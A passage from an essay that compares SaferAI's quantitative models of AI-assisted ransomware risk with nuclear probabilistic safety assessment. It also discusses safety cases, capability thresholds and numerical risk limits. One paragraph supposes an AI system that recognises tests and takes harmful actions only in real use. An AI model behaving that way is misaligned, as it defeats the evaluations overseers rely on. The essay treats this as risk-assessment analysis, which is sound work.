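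ONR would compare a mean with a numerical criterion, but neither figure is a mean. A lognormal distribution with the same 5th and 95th percentiles would have a mean of about $450 million a year.

The human experts expected AI to increase the losses much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much. The two groups' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower.

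In two of the nine scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the mean. A policymaker who saw only the lower estimate could mistake it for evidence that AI was making these attacks less harmful.

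### Questions an inspector would ask

An inspector following ONR's guide to PSA modelling would want to know what the model leaves out. The ransomware scenario excludes 70 of the 80 groups that the analysts thought were attacking companies of this size, including those that get in with stolen passwords. This is reasonable for a single scenario, but nine narrow scenarios do not add up to the total risk from AI-assisted crime. The analysts also chose only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers. The rise in risk in seven of the nine is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence about cybercrime in general.

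New kinds of attack are even harder to include in a model. If amateur hackers never attack uranium-processing plants today, the baseline number of attackers is zero, so analysts have nothing to scale up.

The inspector would also check for bias in the inputs. The analysts assumed that criminals can get around an AI developer's safeguards and that victims do not improve their defences. Both assumptions tend to raise the estimate, while leaving out new kinds of attack lowers it. These errors may not cancel out, just as they may not in a PSA that omits both repairs and a hazard.

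A single judgement can have a large effect. The analysts worked out the number of attempts per group in three ways:

| Basis for the estimate | Attempts per year | Annual losses without AI |
|---|---|---|
| How many attacks ten people could manage | 150 | $77 million |
| Past successes per criminal | 350 | $179 million |
| Income needed to keep the group motivated | 400 | $205 million |

The analysts settled on 200 attempts a year for each group. Their second and third estimates of this number assume that 10% of attempts succeed, but the finished model gives 6.4%. The third estimate also assumes that a group needs about 12 paid ransoms a year. Since about 30% of victims pay, the finished model gives each group fewer than four paid ransoms a year (200 × 0.064 × 0.3). An inspector would ask the analysts to reconcile these figures. Outsiders can find such inconsistencies only because the analysts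 published their working.

One cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline model, and one checked all the simulated experts' estimates. This is much less than the team review American nuclear standards call for. Murray and colleagues also recognise that reviewers who start from a finished model may stay too close to its numbers.

Analysts can update the model for a new AI system by entering its benchmark scores, which is easier than remodelling a reactor. But the scale ends when a system can solve every task, so a much more capable system would get the same estimate. The criminals also change, and average payments to those using LockBit, a well-known ransomware, fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025.

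### Evidence beside the model

The analysts tested the baseline by scaling up its ransom income to an estimated 3,000 criminals. This gave about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that a cryptocurrency analysis company reported for 2024. The check assumes that the criminals all earn about the same, and it covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the modelled losses. When SaferAI published its summary, it had not yet compared the models with records of real incidents. Murray and colleagues advise against using their numbers directly for decisions.

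In a nuclear safety case, deterministic analysis would accompany the PSA. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also begun to use safety cases, but it is hard to calculate how confident to be in one. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. This calculation is wrong if the claims share a hidden assumption, because they are then not independent.

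In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) tried to quantify confidence in an argument that an AI system was not capable enough to help with cyberattacks. They found this difficult, but concluded that producing the numbers could improve the safety case.

### Where the comparison with reactors fails

Wisakanto and colleagues explain that a modern AI system, unlike a reactor's cooling system, does not divide easily into parts with known failure rates. Its developers may also retrain it or release a new version, so its past performance may not be a good guide to its future performance. Failures can be systematic, as they are in reactor software. If a criminal finds a way around the safeguards in one copy of an AI model, the same method will probably work in every identical copy.

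Tests are less informative if a system can recognise them and behave differently in real use. Suppose a system passes enough tests to support a claim that it takes a harmful action in no more than one task in 10,000. If there is a 10% chance that it recognises the tests and takes harmful actions in 1% of real tasks, this possibility alone adds 0.1 × 0.01 to the expected rate, or one harmful action per 1,000 tasks. That is ten times the claimed rate, and more of the same tests would not reduce it.

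These objections matter less for the ransomware model, because its steps describe criminals and their victims rather than the inside of an AI system. Past attacks are on record, and financial loss is a fairly clear end point. The greater difficulty is that criminals respond to incentives. If AI doubled the chance that an attempt succeeded, the model's estimated losses would double. If groups also attacked twice as often because profits were higher, losses would quadruple, unless companies improved their defences.

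The nuclear precedent is little help with this problem, because PSAs usually leave out sabotage and terrorism. It is also of limited use for loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways people can no longer correct. SaferAI is taking a more qualitative approach to that risk.

### Do the estimates mislead?

In the online discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one critic argued for asking experts directly about the total damage instead. Experts who agree on every small question but disagree about the total must disagree about how the parts fit together. Analysts who choose the structure themselves may hide that disagreement. Experts who estimate the total can allow for higher profits, better defences or government intervention, and can use what they know about a particular AI system. The critic doubted that one could learn much from benchmark scores about the potential impact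 of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026 with strong hacking abilities.

SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and often interpret broad ones in different ways. It cited older research in which breaking a question into parts produced better estimates, but accepted that this might not apply to AI. It also conceded that its models' biggest weakness was probably that they treat attackers and defenders as static.

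SaferAI hopes to ask the same experts both the narrow questions and a direct question about the total, which would be a useful test. If their direct estimates were ten times higher than the model's result, the analysts could ask what the experts had in mind that the model left out. Until then, the critic has the stronger case on the total, because the responses missing from the model could easily change the total by more than the narrow questions improve its precision.

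SaferAI's case for quantitative risk models is stronger when they are used to find priorities. It compares its work to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which proved useful even though the NRC partly rejected its findings in 1979. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates were more sensitive to BountyBench scores than to Cybench scores. This could be a reason to develop more tests based on real software, as BountyBench is, although its tasks are also harder, which might explain the difference.

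Rankings need checking too. SaferAI reports that, without AI, gaining administrator rights is a bigger obstacle for attackers than spreading to other machines, and that AI reverses the order. But the most likely baseline probabilities of success are 70% for gaining administrator rights and 65% for spreading, which suggests the opposite order. The mismatch may arise because the range for administrator rights goes down to 25%, which lowers its mean. Such a small difference does not justify moving a company's security budget from one step to the other.

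### Capability thresholds and numerical limits

AI developers' published safety frameworks generally rely on capability thresholds. A developer tests what a system can do and adds safeguards if the system crosses a threshold. A model crosses one of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats.

The practical argument for this approach is that a developer can test a capability before release without guessing how many criminals will use it or how victims will respond, and can act before any harm has occurred. ONR reasons similarly when it concentrates on the hazard because the likelihood of an accident is very uncertain.

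In their paper on methodology, Murray and colleagues object that capabilities are only the source of a risk. Passing or failing a threshold does not show how much harm is likely or how much a safeguard would reduce it. Two capabilities might each look acceptable alone but be dangerous together. A developer under commercial pressure might also interpret vague words such as "meaningful" generously.

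A developer could use the two approaches together by requiring certain safeguards above a capability threshold, whatever the estimated risk, and using a risk model to decide which additional safeguards would help most. Similarly, ONR does not let a low PSA result excuse poor design basis analysis.

Supporters of quantitative models would eventually like regulators to set numerical limits. Under American aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. But the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers express their risk estimates in numbers, words or both, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), so they can follow the code without calculating a probability.

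The ransomware model shows how difficult a numerical limit would be to apply. Suppose a regulator set a limit of $500 million a year for this type of attack:

| Figure compared with the limit | Annual losses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely value | $103 million | Well below |
| Approximate mean | $450 million | Just below |
| 95th percentile | $1.75 billion | More than three times the limit |

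The regulator would have to specify which figure to use and how to treat the human experts, who expected much larger increases. If it used the mean, as ONR does, the result would narrowly pass, but the regulator would still look for ways to reduce the risk.

The limit's effect would also depend on whether it applied to total losses or to the increase caused by one AI system. If similar systems were already available, each new release might add little risk. Every developer could then meet a limit on added risk while total losses kept rising, much as dividing up a nuclear site can make each facility look acceptable.
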